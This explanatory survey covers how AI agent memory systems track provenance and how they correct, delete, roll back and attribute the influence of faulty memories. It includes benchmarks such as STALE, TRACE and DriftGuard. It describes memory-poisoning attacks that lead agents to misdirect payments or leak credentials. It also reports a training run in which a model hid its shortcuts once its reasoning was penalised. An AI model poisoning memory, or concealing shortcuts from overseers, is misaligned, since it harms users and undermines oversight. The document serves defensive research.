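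This account comes entirely from the product's makers. The post doesn't explain how the software decides which episodes contributed to a fact, and it reports no test of how often the links are right. If a model wrongly left an episode out of P(f), nothing in the graph would show the omission. Ding and colleagues, who reviewed temporal knowledge graphs, consider them better than summaries at keeping provenance because the graphs record when each fact held. They add that nobody has validated whether such a graph stays traceable throughout its life as its contents change. Still, keeping the raw episodes has a clear advantage over keeping only derived text, because an auditor who doubts a link can read the original.

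### What current memory systems support

Wang and colleagues rated well-known memory systems on five capabilities. "Yes" means the system has an explicit, documented mechanism, and "partly" means the mechanism works indirectly or only for some kinds of memory. "Data only" means the system exposes the relevant information but doesn't act on it.

| System | What it keeps | Writing | Retrieval | Conflicts | Outdated items | Verification |
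|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | Observations and reflections | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Reflexion | Feedback on past attempts | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| MemoryBank | Long-term history with a user | Partly | Yes | Data only | Data only | No |
| MemGPT | Tiers of memory inside and outside the context | Yes | Yes | Data only | Data only | No |
| LongMem | Long-term memory for a language model | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |
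| Mem0 | Facts extracted from conversations | Yes | Yes | Data only | Partly | Partly |
| A-MEM | Notes that link to one another | Yes | Yes | Data only | Partly | No |

Every system supports writing and retrieval at least partly. None fully supports handling conflicts between items or checking items against evidence. A system that supports writing doesn't necessarily keep the sources of what it writes, and Wang and colleagues find limited support for tracing origins across this group.

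The tools that did better on conflicts and verification are security systems that track how data flows through an agent's run. Two of them, Fides and NeuroTaint, which share a row in the survey, got full marks on both. But they observe memory from outside, and can establish how the current run used an item but not where it came from months ago. Their findings also don't persist after the session.

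At least one of these ratings describes an older design. Wang and colleagues based their rating of Mem0 on a 2025 paper, and the company replaced its algorithm in April 2026. The old version extracted facts and then reconciled them with existing memories by adding, updating or deleting items. Mem0 now says that this second step was "where context got destroyed", because an overwrite could erase key information from the original fact. *Mem0* (2026), an outside review of the open-source code, confirmed in May that the new version only adds items.

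The change improves provenance by protecting old items from being overwritten, but it doesn't resolve conflicts. If the household's supplier changes banks, both account numbers will stay in the store, and the agent that retrieves them has to choose between them. The new code also compares incoming facts with existing ones to avoid duplicates. If it discards a fact because the store already has it, the new source may not be recorded, and an item with three independent sources would look like an item with one. Mem0 also now gives the agent's statements equal standing with the user's, so labeling each item with its author matters more than before.

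*MEMOIR* (2026), a research system, still merges items but checks each merge first. It accepts a merged text only if two scores reach set thresholds and the text is short enough relative to the items it replaces. If the checking model's output is unclear, the system keeps the originals. The merged item inherits the highest importance weight among its sources, but this weight preserves only its ranking and doesn't identify the sources. Newer releases have made consolidation less destructive, but the weakness in conflict handling that Wang and colleagues found largely remains. By its makers' account, Zep does the most to address this weakness, since it records which episode invalidated a fact.

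### Compressing the text but not the record

Most of these failures break a rule that Ding and colleagues call provenance preservation. Consolidation may compress an item's content, v, but it must retain enough of the provenance chain, p, for someone to verify the result, attribute it and later revise it. They don't specify how much is enough. For the household's account number, it would probably be enough to keep a copy of the page, the identity of the agent that wrote the item and a link through the consolidation step.

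The rule conflicts with the reason for consolidating memory. Wang and colleagues observe that compression is part of what makes memory useful, and Ding and colleagues describe summarisation as making memory compact but losing provenance. Jayaram and colleagues encountered a practical problem with unconsolidated memory. When five tasks teach an agent the same lesson, it stores five near-copies, which fill the results of a search that returns only the best few matches. They concluded that memory has to be consolidated before it can be retrieved well.

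Their measurements suggest that the conflict is milder than it looks. They tested agents on 168 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and payments. The model DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of the tasks without memory, 82.7% with a summary of 12 rules, and 89.3% with all 191 items. With only the 47 items that combined two or more lessons, it completed 85.7%. Adding the 144 one-off lessons, which a summariser tends to discard, raised the score by the remaining 3.6 points. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, did better with a selection, completing 55.4% with about 29 items and 51.2% with all 199. That gap is about seven tasks, slightly more than the five that the team treats as noise.

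The software made that selection using two kinds of provenance, the number of lessons supporting each item and the task the item came from. A system with this information can keep everything in the store and give the model a short list for each task. The full lineage can stay outside the model's context, but the prompt still needs a brief label for each item, such as "from one unchecked web page".

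The number of lessons behind a memory item is a compact label, but it can mislead because it reflects only how often a rule recurred. Many lessons supported one of IBM's items, which told the agent to keep requesting pages of results until a page held fewer results than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5, so it took the first page of 5 for the last and missed the remaining results. Jayaram and colleagues rewrote the item by hand, and completion of the hardest tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%. If the item had also linked to its supporting lessons, a reviewer could have checked whether they all came from apps where the agent happened to know the limit.

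## Correcting, deleting and rolling back memory

Lineage shows where a memory item came from, but not whether it is still correct. Suppose the household's assistant had made no mistakes. The heating-oil supplier confirmed its account number, the household typed it in, and every later rewrite kept the link to that message. If the supplier then moves to another bank, the stored number will be the wrong one to pay, even though its source was reliable and can still be traced.

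*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether a memory item m is relevant to a query q and whether the agent may act on it. An item can pass the first test, Rel(m, q) = 1, and fail the second, Adm(m) = 0. The second test depends on the agent's role, what has changed since the item was recorded and which tasks are open. The item's age is a poor guide, because an old constraint may still apply and a recent record may have no authority.

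Invalidation is explicit when the record links a change to the item it affects, for example through a revocation, an end date or a newer value for the same field. If the supplier sends notice of its new account and the system links the notice to the old number, ordinary software can retire the old number. Invalidation is implicit when a premise changes and nothing marks the item as false. Suppose the household mentions that an engineer is replacing its oil boiler with a heat pump. The item "order 1,000 litres every October", which the user dictated, should no longer lead to an order, even though nobody has mentioned it.

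### Noticing that a premise has changed

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for implicit invalidation, in which a later message, combined with general knowledge, implies that an earlier belief is false, but no message says so outright. In Type I cases, both messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In Type II cases, a change in one attribute invalidates another. For example, a user who cycles to work breaks a leg, so the stored commute no longer applies.

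In each of the 400 scenarios, the two messages appear among up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation, and the assistant is then tested with a direct question, a misleading request and an open request. For the cyclist, the direct question is whether the user still cycles to work. The misleading request is for a bike maintenance plan, which assumes the user still cycles. The open request is for a commute plan for the week and mentions neither the bike nor the leg.

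The table gives the percentage of correct responses for some of the systems. LightMem is a memory system from other researchers, and CUPMem is Chao and colleagues' own prototype. All three memory systems in the table run on GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Type I: direct | Type I: misleading | Type I: open | Type II: direct | Type II: misleading | Type II: open | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
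| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 30 | 71 | 69 | 14 | 55 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 30 | 0 | 11 | 9.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 1 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Zep | 10 | 0 | 19 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6.0 |
| CUPMem | 91 | 78 | 32 | 89 | 75 | 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model without a memory system. It usually identified a belief as out of date when asked directly, but responded as if the same belief were still true when a request assumed it. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

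LightMem's main problem was in storing the new message rather than retrieving it. It retrieved the message for 77.5% of the misleading requests and still failed 99% of those. When it stored the message, the old memory was among the three entries it recalled for comparison in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update. Zep can record which source invalidated a fact, but this helps only if the system detects the conflict.

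CUPMem looks for conflicts as soon as new information arrives. It files memories under fixed categories of the user's life, and for each possible change it searches the category concerned and any others the change might affect. If the user reports an injury, for example, it also checks memories about their commute. A language model then marks each old item it finds as keep, stale, replace or unknown. The "unknown" label stops the assistant from relying on an old value when nobody has supplied a new one. When the user later makes a request, only active items can serve as current facts. This helps most with the misleading requests. CUPMem is much weaker on the open ones, where it falls behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, so labelling an item correctly still doesn't ensure that the assistant works out what follows from it.

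### TRACE: checking memory when an agent returns

TRACE makes the check later, when an agent rejoins a team that has carried on without it. Xiong and colleagues use a family trip as an example.

1. **Departure.** The planning agent leaves with a coherent itinerary: the Sunrise Hotel, a 9:00 train and an 8:00 pickup from the hotel. TRACE saves a checkpoint of the shared records that this agent may see, with their sources and a version number. It locks away the agent's private notes.
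2. **Absence.** Sunrise cancels, and a colleague books the Riverside instead. The train moves to 9:30. The pickup is left open. TRACE adds these changes to the checkpoint to form a single current state.
3. **Invalidation.** The recorded replacements remove the old hotel and the old train time. For implicit conflicts, a language model proposes pairs of an old item and a later event that might undermine it, and a second call judges each pair. It rejects the 8:00 pickup because the pickup point was the Sunrise. A later train alone would not have made an early pickup wrong.
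4. **Four gates.** Each remaining item has to pass all four. Authorisation checks that this agent, in this role, may use the item. Time checks that it is still in force. Applicability checks that it suits the current task. Provenance checks that it has a receipt from its source, though not that the source was right.
5. **Coverage.** The surviving items have to be enough for the job. Here they cover the hotel, the train and the family's requirements but not the pickup, so TRACE either blocks the return or starts the agent with an empty memory.
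6. **The signed view.** Once a colleague confirms an 8:30 pickup from the Riverside, TRACE issues a short list of admitted items, signed for this agent, task and version of the shared state. The signature exposes later tampering but doesn't certify that the contents are true. A private note comes back only if the shared item behind it is on the list.

The last rule prevents an agent from recovering a rejected fact from its own notes. Without this rule, accuracy on STALE's Type II cases fell from 52.3% to 42.0% with Qwen3.5. Without the search for implicit conflicts, it fell to 26.5%.

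Xiong and colleagues compared TRACE with five alternatives on three benchmarks, which they adapted so that one agent leaves and four continue. The alternatives include restoring the whole checkpoint and starting with an empty memory. Each cell shows TRACE's overall accuracy in per cent, followed by the best alternative's.

| Benchmark | What changes | Qwen3.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
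|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memora | Explicit replacements | 65.2 / 72.4 | 67.7 / 72.0 | 68.8 / 72.5 |
| STALE Type II | A premise, implicitly | 52.3 / 30.0 | 88.8 / 70.3 | 54.4 / 26.9 |
| ManBench-Return | Teammates push a wrong answer, or the task changes | 94.3 / 96.4 | 98.3 / 98.4 | 92.6 / 96.4 |

TRACE helps a good deal with implicit invalidation. It gives no consistent gain on Memora, where the conversation states which facts have been replaced. An empty memory scores best on Memora because much of the score depends on not repeating obsolete facts.

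The results on ManBench-Return, which derives from a benchmark of how groups of agents spread false beliefs, need more careful interpretation. TRACE admitted 92.6–98.3% of the valid answers and kept out 98.4–99.5% of the invalid ones. No alternative did both, but some could not have, because an empty memory admits nothing valid and a full restore admits everything old. Yet with two of the three models, the agent gave more correct final answers with an empty memory than with TRACE, probably because it could often answer the final question without any memory. In half of the test, the agent had already answered that question correctly before it left. In the other half, the question was new, and at least three of the four teammates had answered it correctly on their own. A test using facts that an agent can't work out for itself, such as a supplier's account number, would probably favour TRACE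 more.

CUPMem was more accurate than TRACE on 60 Type II episodes with Qwen3.5, scoring 80.6% against 58.9%. It used about 2.0 million tokens per episode, 3.99 times as many as TRACE, because it re-examines its memories after every session. TRACE used about 2.3 times as many tokens as the simpler methods. Each episode ended with only three questions, and CUPMem would use far fewer tokens per question in an assistant that answers hundreds of questions between updates.

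TRACE's accuracy on these episodes fell from 73.3% when the agent left early in the history to 43.3% when it left later. Agents that left later brought more memories to check, which is a likelier explanation for the fall than the longer absences Xiong and colleagues suggest. Every agent returned after the last of 50 sessions, so those that left later were away for less time. The larger number of memories would also account for the doubling in tokens. If it is the cause, the method may struggle with agents that have years of memories.

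### Marking an item instead of overwriting it

Overwriting an outdated item destroys its earlier value, which may still be needed. If the household asks in January which account the November payment went to, the right answer is the old number. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, tested overwriting on 100 small cases. A system that rewrote memories in place answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, because it no longer had the earlier values. Their own system, which keeps the text of every item and changes only its status, answered all of them correctly.

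PACMI also passes a change along the links between memories. When new evidence replaces an item, PACMI marks the item "superseded", a claim that rested on it "needs verification", and a decision that used the claim "historical only". Similar items without such a link stay active, which a search for similar text could not guarantee.

The evidence that this cascade improves answers is thin. The system made 3 errors in 300 questions with the cascade and 11 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six memories and the model received up to five at a time, so it usually had the new evidence regardless of the labels. The researchers also supplied the links by hand. A real assistant would have to record them during consolidation or infer them afterwards, and either method would introduce errors.

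### Deleting every copy

A correction keeps the old value for reference, but a user who asks an assistant to forget something wants it gone. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the business-software company Workday, tested whether deletion really removes the information. The researchers planted random codes in users' chat histories, let the system summarise the chats, deleted the codes in various ways and then tried to extract them through the agent.

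Deleting only the raw entry left the code recoverable from the derived summaries in about 20% of instances, much the same as with no deletion. Someone who checked only the raw entries would have concluded that the deletion had completely succeeded. Treating the summaries too reduced recovery to zero, whether the team rewrote them from the cleaned text, scrubbed every copy, or replaced the code with a redaction marker.

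The deletion test used only 50 chat histories, and the 20% mostly reflects how often the summariser had copied a random code into its summary. Summarisers tend to drop such codes and keep facts like an illness or a debt, so a larger share could survive in ordinary use. The test also counted only exact matches, so it would have missed paraphrases.

The experimenters knew the exact string to look for, which operators usually don't. Suppose the household told its assistant in March that money was short, and the assistant later stored "prefers to pay in instalments". A user who asks it to forget the March conversation would want the stored preference reconsidered too, but the two share no words, so only a record that one was derived from the other connects them. Ding and colleagues therefore treat deletion as a cascade through summaries, search indexes, cached prompts, shared memories and learned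 procedures, and call the requirement deletion propagation. They point out that summarising without recording lineage destroys the path the cascade would follow. Many systems only lower the ranking of unused memories, so the right query can still retrieve them. The lineage record may itself contain what the user wants erased, which is a problem if the operator has promised never to alter its logs.

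Deleting every descendant would be excessive, because the household's payment summary has twelve sources besides the bad one. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) describes a safer procedure. The system first withdraws every affected item, so that no agent can use the old summary during the repair. It then builds replacements from what remains and puts each one into service only after validating it and everything it depends on. If rebuilding everything would take too many resources, the method selects which items to restore.

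### Rolling back the payment

Rollback starts with an item already known to be bad and undoes its effects as far as possible. In the household's case, this is the account number from the web page. The operator follows the links forward from it to the summary, to each session that retrieved the summary, and to whatever those sessions did. Suppose this turns up the transfer, another payment due next week, a note that the oil bill is settled, and an email telling the supplier that the money is on its way.

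Ding and colleagues distinguish between rolling back internal state, a partly finished workflow, and effects in the outside world.

| What descends from the bad item | Kind of rollback | Can the operator undo it? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment summary | Internal state | Yes | Withdraw it and rebuild it from the other twelve items |
| Note that the oil bill is settled | Internal state | Yes | Mark it false, since the supplier has had no money |
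| Payment due next week | Workflow | Yes, until it leaves the bank | Cancel it and prepare a new one |
| Completed transfer | External effect | No | Ask the bank to try to recover the money |
| Email to the supplier | External effect | No | Send a correction |

A later transfer back to the household would be compensation, a new action that offsets the old one. A bank or a stranger would have to agree to it, so changing the memory store cannot make it happen.

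Information derived from a faulty memory can still be correct. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that traces what was derived from a faulty memory, keeps whatever has independent support, and reruns only the affected steps that the answer needs. In 150 simulated shopping, travel and customer-support tasks, the method produced a correct answer 85.3% of the time. The best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair, did so 77.3% of the time and needed more model calls.

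Its test of support is lenient, because a single clean source is enough even if it covers only part of the content. The household's payment instruction took the amount from the genuine invoice and the account number from the bad summary. The invoice would probably be enough to keep the whole instruction, including the wrong account number. For payments, the test would have to check each field separately.

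The repairs also didn't always last. When the team repeated the last request using the repaired memory, the error returned in 26.6% of the recovered cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. Rerunning nearly every step cut the rate to 7.1% but took about four times as many model calls. The experiment provides little evidence about cleaning up derived memories, since 141 of the 143 candidates passed the lenient test of support and the method quarantined none. It also began with the faulty memories already identified, whereas the household would first have had to discover the bad number, perhaps from an unpaid supplier.

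Rerunning steps can do new damage. Ding and colleagues describe how an agent restored to an earlier checkpoint tends to word its requests slightly differently, so an outside service treats a retry as a new request. An agent that reran the whole month could pay the electricity bill twice or reuse a permission that the user gave for only one payment. The operator therefore has to record irreversible actions and their results, and use those results in the rerun instead of sending the requests again. The oil bill does need a second payment, but somebody should decide on that separately.

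### Why few systems can roll back

Ding and colleagues divide the life of stored state into ten operations. Six carry information into action: observe, write, validate, organise, retrieve and act. The other four, update, forget, audit and rollback, deal with the state once its consequences are known. Of the 435 works they coded, 127 touch on updating, 66 on forgetting and only 27 on rollback. The rollback count combines all three kinds, so Ding and colleagues think it almost certainly overstates how many works cover rollback of external effects, where rollback matters most.

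One reason for the shortage is that rollback depends on links the system has to record much earlier. Ding and colleagues' rollback traceability rule requires every action to keep a link to the items that justified it, so that if an item is bad, the system can list exactly which actions to examine.

Besides this rule, deletion propagation and preserving provenance, they propose two limits on stored items. First, an item may influence an action only under a permission that is still in force, and permissions may narrow but never silently widen again. Second, a rewrite may not extend an item to new people or purposes. A consolidation step that turned "don't ask about the electricity bill" into "don't ask about bills" would break the second limit, even though the new sentence reads like a fair summary.

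Tests that mark only an agent's answers would miss most such faults, so Ding and colleagues propose the Always-On Evaluation Protocol (AOEP-v0 in its pilot version). It scores how a system changes its stored state and whether it meets its recovery obligations. The design consists of formats for event streams and snapshots of the agent's state, worked episodes, and a validator with a fixed scorecard. A household version might feed in the web page, the consolidation, the payment and the supplier's correction, then check whether the snapshot still contains the wrong number and whether it links that number to the payment.

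The pilot illustrates which necessary fields, such as authority or provenance, current memory software doesn't expose. It tests only whether the fields are exposed, and a system could expose them all but still fill them in wrongly or ignore them when it acts. Ding and colleagues leave running the protocol on real systems to future research, so AOEP-v0 can't yet show how often a deployed assistant would repair a mistake like the household's.

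## Measuring how a past interaction influenced an action

An operator who follows the links forward from a bad memory may find hundreds of actions that the memory could have affected. To narrow the list, the operator has to measure the memory's influence on each one. In the household's case, this means determining whether the planning agent would still have sent the money to the wrong account if the summary had not contained that account's number.

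### Leaving one memory out

Replaying a step with and without an item gives the item's leave-one-out influence. Let M be the memories in the agent's context and a the action under investigation. The influence of an item m is

I(m) = P(a | M) − P(a | M∖{m})

where M∖{m} is M with m removed. Each probability has to come from repeated runs, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and can act differently on identical inputs. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, use the same subtraction to investigate attacks after the fact, with a score for the harmfulness of the output in place of the probability of one action. The method can also measure an item's effect on performance in general. In the "memory surgery" that *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* describes, the researchers delete one of eight workflows from a shopping agent's memory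 file and rerun 50 shopping sessions with everything else unchanged.

A few runs can detect only large effects. If an action occurs about half the time, even 200 runs with the item and 200 without give an estimated difference with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes each comparison three times and takes the majority result. If changing an item altered the action in 30% of comparisons, this procedure would record no effect about 78% of the time. The procedure is adequate for detecting a hijacked payment, where the effect is close to all or nothing, but not for detecting a mild bias.

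The result also depends on how the operator removes the summary. If the operator deletes the whole summary, the payment method disappears along with the account number, and the planning agent might stop only because it has no payment method. If the operator deletes the summary from the store and lets the agent search again, as Tan and colleagues do, another item takes its place. If the store still holds the original item from the web page, the agent would retrieve the wrong number again, and the summary would appear to have had no influence.

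Pan and colleagues avoid both problems. They restore the exact state before the action and have a language model rewrite one memory, removing the suspect instruction and keeping the harmless facts. They then run both versions from that state with the same random seed. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) gives a robot identical current inputs with two different memories. For the household, the closest equivalent would be to replace the wrong account number with the right one and change nothing else.

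A changed action may not matter, since the agent might only have worded the payment reference differently. Pan and colleagues therefore record, for each memory, whether the next action changes, whether a successful attack now fails, whether a policy violation disappears, and whether a failed task now succeeds.

An influence of zero can also mean that the test never gave the item a chance. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, point out that a memory affects an answer only if the system retrieves it. They write its influence on a request q as

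U(m | q) = P(m retrieved | q) × U_R(m | q)

where U_R is the effect of m once it is in the context. If the system never retrieves m for that request, deleting m from the store changes nothing, however strong its effect would have been. On two benchmarks of long conversations, this problem affected 54% and 67% of the memories that the questions required. An operator who used such a test to clear out useless memories would delete many useful ones.

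Their remedy is to reserve a few places in the context for randomly chosen memories, so that each candidate is sometimes present and sometimes absent. This raised the score for distinguishing required memories from others from 0.54 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Estimating the effect separately for each question raised it to 0.78. But no way of averaging over past questions predicted how useful a memory would be for new questions.

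An item's influence is therefore specific to each occasion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant retrieves the household's summary for one request in fifty, and that the summary then changes the outcome 95% of the time. The summary's average influence across all requests is about 0.02, which looks negligible even though the summary determined where the oil payment went.

### When either of two memories was enough

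Suppose nobody notices the first misdirected payment, and the assistant then stores the note "Last paid the heating-oil supplier at the account ending 4471." When the next invoice arrives, the planning agent retrieves both the summary and the note, and either alone is enough to misdirect the money.

Let v(S) be the probability of a misdirected payment when the context contains the set of memories S. Then v(∅) = 0, and v = 1 for the summary alone, for the note alone and for both together. The leave-one-out influence of the summary is v(both) − v(note) = 1 − 1 = 0, and the influence of the note is zero by the same calculation. Leave-one-out assigns no influence to either memory, even though the memories caused the payment, because the outcome is over-determined: either memory is enough to produce it.

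The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages over the orders in which the items could have entered the context. If the summary comes first, it raises the probability from 0 to 1 and the note adds nothing. If the note comes first, it adds 1 and the summary adds nothing. Each item therefore gets (1 + 0)/2 = ½. In general, for n items,

φ(m) = the average, over all n! orders, of v(S ∪ {m}) − v(S)

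where S is the set of items that come before m. The values always add up to the total effect, v(M) − v(∅).

The Shapley value can hide a different distinction. Suppose the payment agent would have prevented the harm by asking the household about the wrong account number, but didn't ask because of a second memory, "prefers not to be asked about routine payments". Both memories were then necessary for the harm, but each again gets one half.

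| Measure | Either memory is enough | Both memories are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one from the full set | 0 each | 1 each |
| Add one to an empty context | 1 each | 0 each |
| Shapley value | ½ each | ½ each |

If both memories are needed to cause the bad payment, correcting one prevents the next, but if either is enough, the operator has to correct both. With two items, the Shapley value is the average of the other two measures, so an investigator should report those as well. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Srivastava, 2026) uses the test that adds one memory to an empty context, and also tests an altered version of the memory to see whether the benefit depends on its exact wording.

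Shapley shares also shrink as copies multiply. If ten items carried the wrong number, each would get a tenth, and a rule that ignored small shares would ignore them all. Lineage shows that the summary and the note both descend from the web page, so an investigator can remove them together and measure the page's influence, which is 1. A coarser test removes every memory at once. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of the long-term safety risks of memory, includes an optional check that counts an unsafe response as memory-induced only if the agent responds safely to the same request without any memory. This test works even when several memories would each have caused the response on their own, but it doesn't identify which memories were responsible.

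Tan and colleagues acknowledge that leave-one-out may work less well when several memories together support the harm. They combine it with a second score, which is higher for memories that contradict similar ones in the store. In one test on a question-answering agent running GPT-4o, an attacker had planted a fifth of the memories through ordinary conversation, and the attack succeeded 70% of the time. Removing the memories with the highest combined scores reduced the success rate to zero, whereas it was 74% after the same number were removed at random. Tan and colleagues measured the improvement on the same tasks they had used to find the bad memories, so other tasks might still trigger bad memories that the audit missed. The contradiction score would help the household only if its store also contained the supplier's real account number.

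### What replays cost

Leave-one-out needs one set of runs with all K memories and another set for each memory removed. If each set has R runs, the total is R(K + 1). An exact Shapley value needs a set for every combination of memories, or R × 2ᴷ runs. The table assumes R = 3.

| Memories in context | Leave-one-out | Exact Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 runs | 48 runs |
| 10 | 33 runs | 3,072 runs |
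| 20 | 63 runs | 3,145,728 runs |

Researchers usually estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders, as *TracLLM* (2025) describes for long documents. Fifty random orders of 20 memories involve at most 952 different combinations, or 2,856 runs at three runs per combination. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compares Shapley values with leave-one-out for choosing passages for a model's context, and finds leave-one-out less accurate but reasonable when computation is limited.

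A single run can also take a lot of time and computation, since it may include dozens of model calls and a simulated bank to receive the payment. An investigator can do this for one disputed transfer, but an assistant can't do it before every action while the user waits.

### Cheaper estimates and what they get wrong

| Estimate | What it measures | What it over-counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
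| Presence in context | Whether the model received the item | Items the model ignored | Items that acted earlier, through a summary |
| Similarity | Whether the item resembles the request | Items on the same topic that changed nothing | Items on another topic that changed the action |
| Attention weights | How heavily the model's internal calculation drew on the item's words | Items the model processed and didn't act on | Decisive items with low weights |
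| A second model as judge | Whether the item looks influential to a reader | Suspicious-looking items | Routine-looking items, and effects that leave no words behind |
| A model trained on replays | The predicted result of a replay | Harmless items, when harmful ones are rare | Whatever the replays missed |

Counting every memory present in the context as an influence over-counts the most. Pan and colleagues tested agents on three benchmarks of memory attacks and found that about 3% to 11% of the retrieved memories had a harmful effect when the runs were replayed. These figures exclude useful influence, because the rewriting step leaves harmless facts in place, but they show that most of the memories in the context did not cause the harm. Even a relevant memory can have no effect, as when an assistant in *Know It, Act on It* remembers a user's pollen allergy but ignores it when planning a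 spring outing.

The system retrieves memories by similarity, so nearly every memory in the context has a high similarity score. Srivastava reports that selecting memories by their measured effect rejected 99% of the harmful ones in 87 test conversations. But the software also used the benchmark's own labels to screen out harmful memories, and its scoring relied on the correct answers. A deployed assistant has neither, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work in practice.

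Pan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of attention as a measure of influence with an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories. A harmless decoy scores high on relevance and attention, while a routine-looking memory supplies an attacker's payment address. Only neutralising the routine-looking memory stops the agent from leaking the user's credentials. This single worked example doesn't show how often attention misleads.

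Attention is a more useful measure of influence when researchers calibrate it against the effects of actually removing parts of the input. *Jevidence* (2026) describes an existing method, AT2, that learns how to weight different parts of a model's attention by predicting how the output changes when random parts of the input are missing. Jevidence instead trains on the results of removing one part at a time. Once trained, AT2 needs only the attention from a single pass through the model. However, the operator needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model as an online service generally don't provide.

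*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) compares several ways of scoring passages by their contribution to an answer. The best method depended on the model, but all of them performed at about chance level in distinguishing passages that supplied the answer from passages that repeated what the model already knew. If a memory says that invoices are usually due within 30 days, for example, a high score doesn't show that the agent needed it. Running the agent without the memory would show whether it did.

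Pan and colleagues also tested judges directly against replays. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 the task, the history and the retrieved memories, and had them rank the memories by risk before the agent acted. The probability that a judge ranked a harmful memory above a harmless one was between 0.56 and 0.85, depending on the benchmark, the agent and whether the judge had seen examples. An investigator who can also show the judge what happened next may get better results.

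Judges have particular trouble with omissions. *Remembering More, Risking More* has its judge match each unsafe passage in a response to a passage in memory, which avoids speculation about what the agent might otherwise have done. But if the household's stored preference led the payment agent not to ask a question, the response contains no passage to match. A judge can also measure support instead of influence. In *MaxShapley* (2025), which divides credit among the sources of a search answer, a model scores how well each group of sources answers the question. A source can therefore get credit for supporting an answer that would have been the same without it.

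Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, DriftGuard, to predict the results of their replays. It scored between 0.77 and 0.94 and outperformed every judge in every comparison, though training on data from the same benchmarks gave it an advantage. It remains a screening tool. On the hardest benchmark, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, it found 55% of the harmful memories at a setting that also flagged 10% of the harmless ones. Only about 4% of the memories were harmful, so roughly four out of five flags would be false alarms.

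Withholding the history of the agent's run lowered DriftGuard's accuracy on all three benchmarks, and shuffling the history lowered it further. This fits Behnam and Wang's finding that a memory's influence depends on the occasion. DriftGuard also has the weakness of leave-one-out, because its training replays neutralise one memory at a time. If either of two memories is enough to cause the harm, both get the label "harmless", and the model learns to pass them.

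### Asking the agent for its reasons

If the household asked the assistant why it paid that account, the assistant would answer in a new session, where the computation behind the payment is no longer available. If it had access to the log, it could read it and produce a plausible explanation, as an outsider could. The text the planning agent wrote before it acted is better evidence, because that text was in its context when it chose the action. But the text can omit factors that influenced the action, and training can make such omissions more common.

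During a training run at Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes there. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention its shortcuts less often.

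The run was small, didn't contribute to any production model, and involved shortcuts rather than memories. But developers could easily make the same mistake with memory. If they penalised an agent for writing that it had relied on an unverified web page, it might learn to keep relying on the page without saying so.

At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. An agent's account is therefore a sensible guide to which memories to test first, but a memory missing from the account may still have influenced the action.

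### Tracing a failure to a memory operation

A replay can show that the wrong account number in the summary caused the payment. To prevent the next failure, an engineer also needs to know which operation was at fault, such as extracting, updating or retrieving a fact, or using it in the answer. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *MemTrace* on four memory systems: Mem0, EverMemOS, a system that searches stored messages, and a "long-context" system that repeatedly updates one running text. They ran the systems on three public sets of long simulated conversations and collected 1,514 errors. From these they built a benchmark of 160 failures, in which human annotators marked the faulty operation.

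Their method adds recording statements to each system's code, which produce a graph of the operations and the data passed between them. A language-model agent then traces information forward from the original messages most relevant to the failed question, checking whether each operation's output is right given its input. It stops at the earliest faulty operation whose correction would have made the answer correct.

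Deng and colleagues define that last condition by imagining that the faulty operation gives the correct output and every later step works perfectly. The method therefore relies on a structured judgement about a counterfactual. They don't test the condition by replaying the run, because replaying a long history would take too much computation and a later step could still fail for its own reasons.

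The table shows how often each approach identified the right operation with GPT-5.4, in per cent.

| Approach | Long-context | Message search | Mem0 | EverMemOS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the flattened log | 0 | 52.5 | 5 | 17.5 | 18.8 |
| Follow the graph | 20 | 65.8 | 59.2 | 7.5 | 38.1 |
| Search the operations by keyword | 7.5 | 87.5 | 55 | 35 | 46.3 |

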